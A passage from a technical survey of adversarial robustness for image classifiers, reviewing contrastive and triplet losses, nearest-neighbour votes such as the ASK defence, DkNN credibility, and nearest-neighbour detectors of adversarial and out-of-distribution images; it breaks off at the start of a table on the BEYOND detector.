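Training the features first and the output layer later raises the question of why robustness should carry over. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, give an answer for contrastive pre-training. Let $q$ be the distribution of clean features and $q_a$ their distribution under an attack $a$. For the best linear output layer, they derive a bound of the form

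$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \le \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + A} \; \left(1 + \sqrt{\max_a D(q_a, q)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the average square root of the cross-entropy under attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss on clean images, and $A$ depends on how negative examples are sampled and weighted during training. $D$ measures how much the two distributions differ. The bound suggests that pre-training should make the clean contrastive loss small and keep attacked features where clean features normally lie.

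The theory assumes that positive pairs are independent examples of the same class, which fits the supervised contrastive loss better than training without labels. It can also miss successful attacks, because $D$ compares clean and attacked features without their class labels. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and an attacker can move the features of every A image to where those of B images normally are, and vice versa. The overall distribution of features stays the same, so $D$ is zero, yet a classifier that is perfect on clean images gets every attacked image wrong. The cluster leaping that Su and colleagues observed is close to this case. Attacked features must stay among clean features of their own class, not just among clean features in general. Comparing the distributions separately for each class would address this, and it is closer to what the supervised losses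 do in practice.

### Contrastive losses and generated training images

Park and colleagues also tested their loss against a much stronger baseline. A method that had topped the RobustBench ranking trains with TRADES on CIFAR-10 plus images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They added their contrastive loss to it, using a WideResNet-28-10, a million generated images and the same batch size and number of epochs:

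| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with generated images | 90.91% | 64.18% | 63.07% |
| With the contrastive loss added | 91.79% | 64.31% | 62.94% |

The contrastive loss improved clean accuracy by 0.9 points but had essentially no effect on robustness. The generated images seem to matter far more. Zhou and colleagues measured 51.11% under AutoAttack for TRADES without generated images on the same type of network, about 12 points lower. The two training recipes differ in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole gap. Larger networks trained with generated images do better still.

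Contrastive losses and extra data may solve the same problem. A contrastive loss gets more information from each batch by comparing its images with one another, which may be less useful when the network has a million additional images to learn from. A single comparison can't establish this, but it casts doubt on whether the gains of one or two points on smaller training sets would carry over to the most robust networks.

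## Adversarial training for a nearest-neighbour classifier

Almost all the tests of triplet and contrastive losses with adversarial training attacked the network's output layer and scored its predictions. A nearest-neighbour vote uses the same features differently, so it needs a separate test, with an attack aimed at the vote. Adversarial training should make the vote more robust, because it makes hidden layers respond less to small changes in an image. But the vote may still be no harder to fool than the output layer it replaces.

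### A vote on adversarially trained features

Sitawarin and Wagner combined adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour vote in 2019, alongside their MNIST test of the separating loss. They trained a small network on adversarial digits whose perturbations were limited in Euclidean norm, then classified each digit by a vote among its 75 nearest neighbours in the network's third convolutional layer. The mean perturbation needed to change the vote was 3.04, compared with 2.11 for a vote on ordinary features and 2.91 for the adversarially trained network's own output. On clean digits, the vote was 97.3% accurate and the network's own output was 94.7% accurate.

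Adversarial training cut the average Jacobian norm of the features from 26.2 to 1.8 and their local intrinsic dimension from 8.5 to 6.5. So it clustered the digits, as the separating loss had, but without making the features more sensitive. (A change of scale may account for part of the fifteen-fold drop in the norm.)

They then repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation | Accuracy at limit 0.5 | Accuracy at limit 1 | Accuracy at limit 1.5 |
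|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, output layer | 92.99% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary network, vote | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, output layer | 80.45% | 1.24 | 68.5% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| Adversarially trained, vote | 79.45% | 2.30 | 74.5% | 63.7% | 51.5% |

The nearest-neighbour vote was easier to fool than the output layer on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained network it nearly doubled the mean perturbation needed to fool the classifier and lowered clean accuracy by one point. If the second result is right, replacing the output layer of an adversarially trained network with a vote is a very effective defence that loses little accuracy.

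However, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the output layers with CW but the votes with the heuristic attack from their earlier MNIST test. If the heuristic is weaker, the vote will look more robust than it is. The size of the gain is also surprising. The training attack took eight steps of 0.05, so it could move an image by only about 0.4, yet the vote was still right on half of the images at a perturbation limit of 1.5.

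The heuristic attack overstated the robustness of one MNIST network. After adversarial training with a maximum-norm limit, the network's vote appeared very robust to this attack, but a much slower attack that uses only the predicted labels succeeded with far smaller changes, about 2.0 on average over the first hundred digits. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the difference to misleading gradients. The two attacks gave roughly similar results on the network trained with a Euclidean limit, which supports the 3.04 figure, but they did not make this comparison on CIFAR-10.

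### The 2020 re-evaluation

A year later Sitawarin and Wagner published a better attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their first attack chose a group of training images at the start and moved the input towards that same group throughout. The new attack updates its estimate of which training images matter as the input moves, considers nearby images of the right class as well as the wrong one, and tries several starting points.

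For a single nearest neighbour on raw pixels, an exact method can find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and each attack can be compared with it. On a task with two digit classes, the smallest change averaged 2.48. The new attack's changes averaged 2.75, which is 11% larger, and the 2019 attack's averaged 3.43, which is 39% larger.

They then attacked three neighbour-based defences on MNIST, using the first 100 digits that each one classified correctly. One votes in the last convolutional layer only, one is DkNN with four layers, and the third votes on a compressed combination of features from several layers. The mean perturbations were:

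| Classifier | Ordinary network, 2019 attack | Ordinary network, 2020 attack | Adversarially trained, 2019 attack | Adversarially trained, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in one layer | 2.10 | 1.52 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| DkNN | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Vote on compressed features | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

CW needed a mean perturbation of 1.40 against the ordinary network's output layer and 2.83 against the adversarially trained network's. The 2019 attack needed 2.93 against the one-layer vote on adversarially trained features, which made the vote look slightly more robust than the output layer. The new attack needed only 2.30, well below the output layer's 2.83. None of the three defences, with either kind of network, was more robust than the output layer of an adversarially trained network.

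On clean digits, the vote in one layer of the adversarially trained network was still more accurate than the output layer (98.7% compared with 96.5%), so it gave up some robustness for accuracy. On the ordinary network, fooling the one-layer vote or DkNN still took slightly larger changes than fooling the output layer. But if the new attack overestimates the required change by the same 11% as on raw pixels, the true value for the one-layer vote is about 1.37, and its advantage disappears.

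The re-evaluation covered only MNIST, so nobody has corrected the CIFAR-10 figure of 2.30. The new attack reduced the estimates in the table by 8% to 37%. A 37% reduction would leave the CIFAR-10 vote at 1.44, still above the output layer's 1.24. Eliminating the advantage would take a 46% reduction, which is possible because the CIFAR-10 network is deeper and has more places where a gradient-based attack can get stuck. I would treat the CIFAR-10 result as unconfirmed and the MNIST version as refuted.

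### When the attack ignores the vote

Other papers have replaced the output layer of an adversarially trained network with a vote, but attacked only the original output layer. Their results therefore give only an upper bound on the vote's robustness.

*AGKD-BML* (2021), which proposes its own training method, tested a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. Under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the vote was 47.5% accurate and the output layer 45.6% after standard adversarial training, compared with 51.7% and 51.6% after training with Mao and colleagues' triplet loss. On Tiny ImageNet, standard adversarial training gave 20.2% and 19.6%, but the vote lost almost six points of accuracy on clean images. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that a vote and the output layer perform similarly. One would expect this in the last hidden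 layer, because both classifiers use the same features just before the label is assigned.

The paper's own method scored 71.1% with a vote and 71.0% with the output layer, but this agreement doesn't show that either is robust. Versions trained on ten-step attacks, which should be stronger training, scored only about 51% under AutoAttack.

Earlier layers can give a different picture. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, adversarially trained a VGG16, an image classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers, and voted in its third and fourth blocks. They also tried adding attacked copies of the training images to the stored ones, on the grounds that an attacked test image should resemble them more closely. On CIFAR-10, under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255:

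| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, vote | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained, output layer | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| Adversarially trained, vote | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| Adversarially trained, vote with attacked copies stored | 78.44% | 50.48% |

The vote seems to add 15 points to the output layer's robust accuracy, and the stored attacked copies another four. These gains may be overstated, because PGD was maximising the network's cross-entropy, which didn't reward changing the neighbours in the middle of the network more than was needed to change the final label.

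### The adversarial soft kNN loss

The same three researchers and others then designed an attack for the vote and a way of training against it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, start from a loss that compares an attacked image $x'$ with reference images from every class. Let $r_{c,1}, \dots, r_{c,K}$ be the $K$ reference images of class $c$, and let $A_{c,k}$ be the similarity between the features of $x'$ and those of $r_{c,k}$ in the chosen layer. With $C$ classes and true class $y$, the adversarial soft kNN (ASK) loss is

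$$\ell_{\text{ASK}} = -\log \frac{S_y}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} S_c}$$

where $S_c$ measures how similar the attacked image is to class $c$ as a whole. The attack and the defence use different versions of it:

$$S_c^{\text{attack}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{c,k}\right) \qquad\qquad S_c^{\text{defence}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{A_{c,k}}$$

The similarity is either the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors or minus their Euclidean distance, divided in both cases by a temperature $\tau$. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the cosine as well, which makes sense only if "cos" there means cosine distance.)

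A small example shows why the attack averages the similarities first. With two classes and $K = 2$, suppose the attacked image has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to its classmates and 0.7 to both images of the other class, and $\tau = 0.1$. A vote among the three nearest neighbours already gives the wrong label, by two to one. The closest classmate dominates the defence version, which assigns the right class a probability of $(e^9 + e^5)/(e^9 + e^5 + 2e^7) \approx 0.79$, for a loss of 0.24. The attack version averages the similarities to 0.7 for each class, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. An attacker using the attack version has to move the image away from its classmates as a group, which is closer to what changes a vote.

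With cosine similarity, the defence version is exactly the soft nearest-neighbour loss for a single point, computed on feature vectors of length one at a temperature of $T = 2\tau$. The choice of points is new: the single point is an attacked image, and its neighbours come from a reference set with the same number of images from each class.

### Choosing the reference images

The attack uses as reference images the $K$ training images of each class that lie closest to the clean image in the layer under attack. These usually include the images that will take part in the vote. When Wang and colleagues instead drew the reference images from other classes at random, the attack was weaker, and the vote's accuracy on the third block of an adversarially trained VGG16 was 46.4% rather than 35.1%.

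A search like this is too slow during training because the features of every stored image change at each step. The defence therefore draws a reference batch with a fixed number of images from each class. This also ensures that every point has reference images of the same class, whereas the ordinary soft nearest-neighbour loss uses random batches in which some points may have none. However, most of the reference images are not the neighbours whose votes would determine the predicted class.

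The ASK attack chooses its reference images once, around the clean image, and keeps them as the image changes. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack updates them during the search because the original neighbours become less useful for directing it. The ASK attack may therefore miss some changes that would work.

### The mutual-information bound

Wang and colleagues also give the loss an interpretation in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If $X^+$ stands for the reference images of the true class, they derive

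$$\mathrm{MI}(X^+, x') \ge \log(C - 1) - \ell_{\text{ASK}}$$

with the loss averaged over images. A low loss then implies that the attacked image still reveals a lot about the neighbours of the original.

The derivation starts from the best possible similarity score, which is proportional to $p(r \mid x')/p(r)$, the factor by which seeing $x'$ makes a reference image $r$ more likely. It then puts this score into the loss, replaces the sum over the other classes with its expected value, $C - 1$, and drops a 1 inside the logarithm to get the bound. Replacing the sum is an approximation, and it treats the images from other classes as draws from the whole dataset.

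That assumption can make the bound false when the classes have very different sizes. Suppose 99% of all images belong to one of ten classes, and the other nine classes share the rest equally. The label then carries only about 0.08 nats of information (a nat is a bit measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2). If the reference images are random members of the right class, they can't share more information than that with $x'$. But a network that separates the classes perfectly would still have a loss near zero, and the formula would give a lower bound of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ nats. CIFAR-10 has equal classes, so this failure doesn't arise there.

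The bound is less useful to an attacker, because raising the loss lowers the bound but not necessarily the mutual information. Mutual information can stay high even when every vote is wrong, for example if an attack swaps the classes in a fixed way. Tran and colleagues' bound has the same weakness. A defender needs the attacked image to resemble its own class, which the loss encourages but mutual information doesn't measure.

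### Training against two attacks

The ASK defence attacks each training image twice. One attack produces $x^{\text{ce}}$, which maximises the cross-entropy at the output layer, and the other produces $x^{\text{ask}}$, which maximises the ASK loss in a hidden layer. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ \mathrm{CE}\left(x_i^{\text{ce}}, y_i\right) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{ASK}}\left(x_i^{\text{ask}}\right) \right]$$

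Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives standard adversarial training. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 1, $\tau$ was 0.1, and the ASK loss acted on the fourth block. Applying the loss there made both the third and fourth blocks more robust, but applying it to the third alone didn't make the fourth robust.

The ASK defence resembles Park and colleagues' adversarial feature alignment, which also attacks the arrangement of features. Unlike Park and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained the output layer and the hidden layers together, and tested the nearest-neighbour vote as well as the network's output.

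### With and without a soft nearest-neighbour term

Their main comparison has three networks: one with standard adversarial training, one with a soft nearest-neighbour term added on the fourth block, and one with the ASK loss there. They used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The votes use five neighbours, the limit is 8/255, and "SNN" stands for the soft nearest-neighbour term:

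| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, SNN | CIFAR-10, ASK | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, SNN | Imagenette, ASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in block 3, ASK attack | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Vote in block 4, ASK attack | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Vote in both blocks, ASK attack | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Output layer, PGD | 31.65% | 30.9% | 40.36% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 29.9% |
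| Output layer, clean images | 84.46% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 82.6% |

In block 4 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary soft nearest-neighbour term provides most of the improvement. It adds 5.0 points to standard adversarial training, while the ASK loss adds 6.9. The gap between the two is slightly larger under the worst of the paper's three attacks on the nearest-neighbour vote. The worst results are 36.7% for standard adversarial training, 41.15% with the soft nearest-neighbour term and 43.6% with the ASK loss. The three attacks are the ASK attack, Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack, and the *AdvKNN* attack (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which trains a small network to imitate the vote and then attacks that network.

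The soft nearest-neighbour term helped much less elsewhere. It accounted for 3.2 of the 7.6 points gained in block 3 and 0.9 of the 4.9 gained when both blocks vote. At the output layer it slightly lowered accuracy under PGD, while the ASK loss raised it by almost nine points. So the soft nearest-neighbour term made the neighbours in one hidden layer more reliable but did not make the whole network more robust.

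On Imagenette the term lowered the accuracy of two of the three votes, and the ASK loss beat it by 0.3 points in block 4. With 3,925 test images, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so that difference means little. The ten-point gain at the output layer is much larger and comes from an attack unrelated to the ASK loss.

The paper doesn't give the sign of the term's weight, even in the appendix, so we can't tell whether the term separated or mixed the classes. The paper introduces the loss as Frosst and colleagues' regulariser, which suggests a negative weight and mixed classes. But a positive weight, as in the ASK loss, would be a more natural choice for helping a neighbour vote. The 41.7% figure therefore isn't evidence for either side of the argument over entanglement.

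It is also unclear which part of the ASK method produces the gain over the soft nearest-neighbour term. The two formulas are nearly the same, so the gain could come from the second attack, the balanced reference batch or, if that term mixed the classes, the opposite sign. Applying a soft nearest-neighbour loss that separates the classes to the same attacked images, with an ordinary batch, would narrow this down.

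### How strong is the baseline?

The standard network in this comparison is a weak baseline because it was trained on attacks with a limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Imagenette, while the tests above use 8/255. Bui and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-20, a far smaller network than VGG16, scored 48.1% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.36% for the output layer of the ASK-trained network.

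The listed settings for the ASK defence don't include a limit on the size of the image changes used in training. If that limit was larger than the baseline's, this alone could produce much of the gain. The defended network's higher accuracy on clean images counts against that explanation, since training with a larger limit usually lowers clean accuracy. Under PGD at 4/255, the baseline's training limit, accuracy at the output layer was also higher with the ASK loss (65.94%) than without it (58.34%).

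Wang and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy part with TRADES. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, adding the ASK loss raised the accuracy of the vote in block 4 from 30.6% to 36.9%, and of the vote in blocks 3 and 4 together from 33.1% to 40.1%. The gain in block 3 alone was less than a point. At 4/255, the gains were between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The ASK loss therefore helps with more than one kind of adversarial training, but the gain depends heavily on the layer and the perturbation limit.

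### How strong is the attack?

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the ASK attack is clearly the best of the three designed for the nearest-neighbour vote. In block 4 it reduced accuracy to 36.7%, compared with 50.5% for the *AdvKNN* attack and 50.8% for Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack. But the two older attacks may not have been working properly. When the vote used both blocks, they reduced accuracy only to about 54%, while the ASK attack reduced it to 41.0%. In Wang, Chen and Hero's experiment, ordinary PGD, which isn't designed for the vote, had reduced accuracy to 46.66% on a VGG16 with the same training limit. The two networks are not identical, but an attack designed for the vote should do at least as well as PGD. On the network with the soft nearest-neighbour term, one of the older attacks did slightly better than the ASK attack.

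Increasing the ASK attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy in block 4 by less than a percentage point for each of the three networks, to 35.96%, 40.9% and 42.87%. Using more neighbours did not weaken the attack when the attack used the same number. With both blocks voting, accuracy stayed near 40% or 41% as the number of neighbours grew from 15 to 75. Hiding which layer votes helped only if the attacker guessed wrong. The block 4 vote kept 55.2% accuracy under an attack on block 3, but only 37.1% under an attack on both blocks.

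However, more steps don't fix an attack that targets the wrong images. The comparison leaves out Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack, which was designed to avoid that problem and had already changed the ranking on MNIST. The ASK defence also has an advantage in any test that uses the ASK attack, because it was trained against nearly the same loss. Ten training runs per method agreed to within about 0.2 points, so the result is repeatable under this attack, but it may not hold under a different one.

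No other group seems to have tested the ASK defence since. The networks and datasets in the original paper are small, and its output-layer results use PGD alone. A convincing test would involve training all three networks with the same limit, attacking their votes with updated reference images and several starting points, and running AutoAttack on their output layers.

### Robust votes without adversarial training

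*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) compared a single-nearest-neighbour classifier with TRADES on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The nearest-neighbour classifier had higher average accuracy under attack. It also outperformed almost all of 69 published robust models when the perturbations differed slightly from those used to train the models, so adversarial training can fit a network closely to one kind of perturbation.

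This doesn't make the nearest-neighbour classifier a practical substitute. Telling two classes apart is much easier than choosing among ten. The paper's theorem guarantees robustness to small changes in the training images, which the classifier has stored with their labels, but a new photograph may have no close neighbour of its own class.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) addresses the other half of the problem, the network's sensitivity. Its classifier compares features with stored prototypes, and training limits how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. As with the margin guarantee for nearest neighbours, robustness in feature space then implies robustness to changes in the image. No result for the ASK defence can guarantee this, but the guarantee is only useful if the network still separates the classes widely enough under this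 limit.

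## Detecting adversarial inputs by their neighbours

A detector succeeds on an attacked image if it flags the image, even when the classifier's predicted label is wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every image has a perfect true-positive rate but also flags every clean image.

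### Counting labels or measuring distance

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton expect mixed classes to help detection, because an outlier with none of the shared features should have fewer neighbours of the predicted class than a normal image. The opposite argument is that compact classes leave empty space between them, where outliers are easy to spot.

The two arguments apply to different scores. Compact classes help detectors that measure the distance to the neighbours, but they can hurt detectors like DkNN, which counts the neighbours' labels and ignores how far away they are. Suppose class A has training images at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in some layer, class B has them at 10, 10.1 and 10.2, and an unfamiliar image is at 3. Its three nearest neighbours all belong to A, so their labels agree perfectly. But its third neighbour is 3.0 away, compared with 0.15 for a normal image at 0.05, so a detector that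 measures distance would flag it.

Too much mixing causes the reverse problem. With ten equally common classes and 75 neighbours, a completely mixed layer gives every image about 7 or 8 neighbours of each class, whether or not the image is normal, so the count can't distinguish outliers from normal images. Partial mixing could work if normal images kept, for example, 40 neighbours of their own class while outliers had perhaps a dozen from their most common class.

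### Credibility on entangled networks

Frosst and colleagues compared DkNN on entangled and ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They attacked the test images with perturbations from 0.01 to 0.5 in the maximum norm, then plotted DkNN's average credibility at each size against its accuracy. The attacks were FGSM, BIM with 1,000 steps, and BIM examples transferred from another network trained either with the same entangling reward or with cross-entropy alone. They report that credibility followed accuracy more closely on the entangled networks in every case.

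They explicitly don't claim robustness, and the evidence is limited. It consists of plots, without correlation coefficients or detection rates, and the SVHN curves average only two runs. The attacks targeted the network's output and were not designed to raise credibility. With a perturbation limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn any image uniformly grey, so results for the largest perturbations are weak evidence about realistic attacks.

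The plots also can't show how well credibility separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose DkNN is right on half of a set of attacked images and its average credibility is 0.5. The plot would show the same point whether DkNN gave every right answer a credibility of 1 and every wrong answer 0, making it a perfect detector, or gave every image 0.5, making it useless as one.

Frosst and colleagues describe the ideal as 100% credibility for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, but credibility doesn't measure the probability of being right. For a clean image, it is the chance that another random clean image has neighbours that disagree with its label at least as much, so without ties the average would be one half. With ties it is

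$$\text{average credibility} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr(\text{two clean images tie})$$

Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of clean MNIST digits had a credibility between 0.9 and 1, presumably because all their neighbours agreed. Ties among those digits alone would give an average credibility of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.55^2 \approx 0.65$. The measured average was 0.66, although DkNN classified 98.8% of the digits correctly. Mixing the classes should make neighbours agree completely less often and so move the average for clean digits towards 0.5, further from the stated ideal.

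Credibility makes it easy to control false positives. A threshold of 0.1 flags at most about 10% of clean images, provided they resemble the calibration images.

### The triplet loss doesn't give the same benefit

Frosst and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to maximise a triplet loss in each hidden layer, since doing so also mixes the classes. Under FGSM, maximising the triplet loss did not improve the relation between credibility and accuracy, and seemed to have the opposite effect to the soft nearest-neighbour loss.

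The paper's explanation comes from an experiment that moved random points in two dimensions. Maximising the triplet loss packed the points densely around a circle, while maximising the soft nearest-neighbour loss spread them throughout the space. If the same happens in hidden layers, the spread matters more than the mixing. Scale is another possible cause, because the paper's triplet loss does not limit the length of the features, so a network could keep raising it by enlarging them. Minimising the soft nearest-neighbour loss over temperature prevents this.

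### Transferred attacks and unfamiliar images

An attacker without access to a network can attack a substitute and hope that the same images fool the target. Frosst and colleagues found that this worked less well with entangled networks. An ordinary network kept high accuracy on all three datasets against attacks made on an entangled network. Frosst and colleagues also used t-SNE to map the gradients of targeted FGSM attacks. The gradients from two ordinary networks formed shared clusters, but those from two entangled networks, or from one of each kind, did not.

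Weak transfer helps only against attackers who can't inspect the network or train a good copy. It is also hard to interpret, because a network whose gradients mislead an attack would also produce adversarial examples that transfer poorly. Frosst and colleagues use transferred attacks to rule out common forms of gradient masking, but Mustafa and colleagues' network passed a similar check and still had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

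They tested natural outliers by giving CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on SVHN house numbers. In a t-SNE map of the class scores, the ordinary network placed many photographs near the digits and labelled them confidently, while the entangled network placed them in a separate cluster. The same happened when networks trained on MNIST were given notMNIST, a set of letters in computer fonts. The entangling reward applies to every layer except the class scores, so any effect on those scores is indirect.

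DkNN may not need entanglement to detect natural outliers. Papernot and Frosst report that DkNN on ordinary networks gave consistently low credibility to both the notMNIST letters and the CIFAR-10 photographs, even where the networks' own confidence was high. Entanglement can improve little on that unless it also reduces the number of normal images with low credibility.

### Attacks that reach high credibility

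Sitawarin and Wagner measured how many of their attacks on DkNN's neighbours would pass a credibility threshold on ordinary networks. A threshold of 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, because it rejected some digits that DkNN had classified correctly. It still let through 28% of the attacked digits at a perturbation limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

These figures probably understate the problem, because the attack was designed to produce a wrong label, not to raise credibility. When it minimised the Euclidean size of the changes, the successful ones averaged 2.16 and gave a mean credibility of only 0.05. Letting the changes grow to about 3.4 raised the mean credibility to 0.38, and DkNN classified 0.6% of the digits correctly. The larger changes evidently let the attack replace many of the remaining neighbours from the original class.

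Papernot and Frosst object that some of these digits are ambiguous even to a person, such as a 3 whose loops have closed into an 8. This objection is reasonable for the largest changes. Frosst and colleagues did not run the useful test for entanglement, which would be to attack entangled and ordinary networks in this way, with a term that rewards credibility, and compare how many wrong answers pass at the same false-positive rate.

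### Distance in compact features

The best evidence for compact classes comes from natural outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale each image's last-hidden-layer features to length one and measure their distance to the features of the $k$th nearest training image. They flag the image if this distance exceeds a threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass. The method needs no examples of outliers.

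They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss, and used $k = 50$. The table shows the share of outliers that the detector missed:

| Outliers | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| LSUN | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| iSUN | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 8.09% |
| Places365 | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| Average | 29.15% | 11.07% |

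The contrastive loss helped overall, but not on every type of outlier. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reduced the average share of missed outliers from 54.68% to 38.47%, but raised the share on textures from 10.90% to 15.55%. Outliers that resembled the training images remained difficult to detect. The network trained on CIFAR-10 with this loss missed 38.83% of images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but the same kind of photographs.

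Sun and colleagues credit the gain to compact, normalised features. Normalisation clearly matters, since leaving it out on ImageNet raised the share of missed outliers by about 61 percentage points. Raw distance is misleading because normal images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, which puts normal images farther from one another. The evidence for compactness is weaker, because the contrastive CIFAR-10 network was also trained for longer than the cross-entropy one (500 epochs rather than 100).

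*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) reports that contrastive training without labels can compete with supervised methods on outliers very unlike the training data, but is ineffective on those that resemble it.

### Why an attacker is harder to detect than an outlier

Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible detector under certain assumptions. One is that outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the regions where normal features are dense. That is a reasonable starting point for photographs of unknown objects, but an attacker can move an image's features into a dense region.

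The margin argument for nearest neighbours shows how much a distance check can help. Suppose the system uses one neighbour and flags any image whose nearest stored neighbour is more than $t$ away in feature space. Let $d_w$ be the distance from a clean image to the nearest stored image of a wrong class, and $L$ the network's Lipschitz constant. To get a wrong label without an alarm, the attacker has to bring the features within $t$ of a wrong-class image. The perturbation $\delta$ must therefore satisfy

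$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{d_w - t}{L}$$

Without the detector, the guarantee is $(d_w - d_r)/(2L)$, where $d_r$ is the distance to the nearest image of the right class. If the clean image passes the check, $d_r$ is at most $t$, so the detector can at most double the guarantee. For ten fully collapsed classes whose centres are 1.49 apart, a detector with a threshold of 0.2 raises the guarantee from about $0.75/L$ to $1.29/L$.

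Compact classes help because they allow a small $t$ and a large $d_w$, but Su and colleagues' attacks on collapsed networks suggest that they can't make up for a large $L$. Natural outliers are easier to detect because nobody chose their pixels to exploit the network's most sensitive directions.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows how quickly a detector can fail once the attacker takes it into account. The attack changes a CIFAR-10 image until people can no longer recognise it, while a ResNet-18 still gives the original label with full confidence. The main detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from a class average, relative to how widely the features normally vary in each direction. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 70% of SVHN images, 98% of ordinary PGD examples and 100% of the new images.

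Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight of 0.001, and detection fell from 100% to zero. The attack still succeeded every time, and the perturbation stayed about the same size. A second detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. The same penalty also defeated detection on an adversarially trained network.

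A kNN detector based on cosine distance, like the one Sun and colleagues proposed, flagged none of these images even before the attack was adapted, because their features still pointed in nearly the same direction as normal ones. This experiment didn't test supervised contrastive features, and it allowed much larger changes to the images than the usual limit of 8/255, which gives an attacker far more freedom. But it does show that good results on natural outliers, or on attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector, can't establish that a detector is secure.

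Detection results also depend on how researchers set the threshold. One of Borji's detectors seemed to catch every adaptive attack when its threshold came from the images used to fit the detector, but with that threshold it wrongly flagged 77% of held-out clean images. With a properly set threshold, it caught none of the attacks.

### Comparing an image with altered copies

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents BEYOND, a detector that uses 50 altered copies of the input as its neighbours instead of searching the training set. It makes the copies by cropping, flipping and changing the colours. The features come from a second network, trained without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. BEYOND flags the input if too few copies get the label that the main classifier gave the original, or if too few have features close to the original's.

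In the 2024 conference version, He and colleagues compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image looks more suspicious to the detector than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. These attacks targeted only the classifier:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 61.6% | 51.2% | 52.1% | 78.0% |
| kNN | 61.8% | 54.5% | 52.7% | 51.1% |
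| BEYOND | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

DkNN was barely better than guessing at detecting PGD and AutoAttack inputs on CIFAR-10, even though neither attack targeted its neighbours. One likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can move the features well inside the wrong class.

BEYOND relies on a clean image's features staying stable when the image changes in harmless ways, while an attack's effect is likely to be less stable under those changes. Its features come from training without class labels, so its success isn't evidence for compact classes.

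To evade it, an attacker must fool the classifier, make the copies agree with the wrong label and keep the copies' features close to the original's. He and colleagues argue that the last two goals conflict, so their gradients partly cancel. They tested this with Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to stop progress against the classifier from undoing progress against the detector. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, where an attack fails if the detector flags the image or the classifier labels it correctly.

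| Classifier protected by BEYOND | Limit 0.01 | Limit 8/255 |
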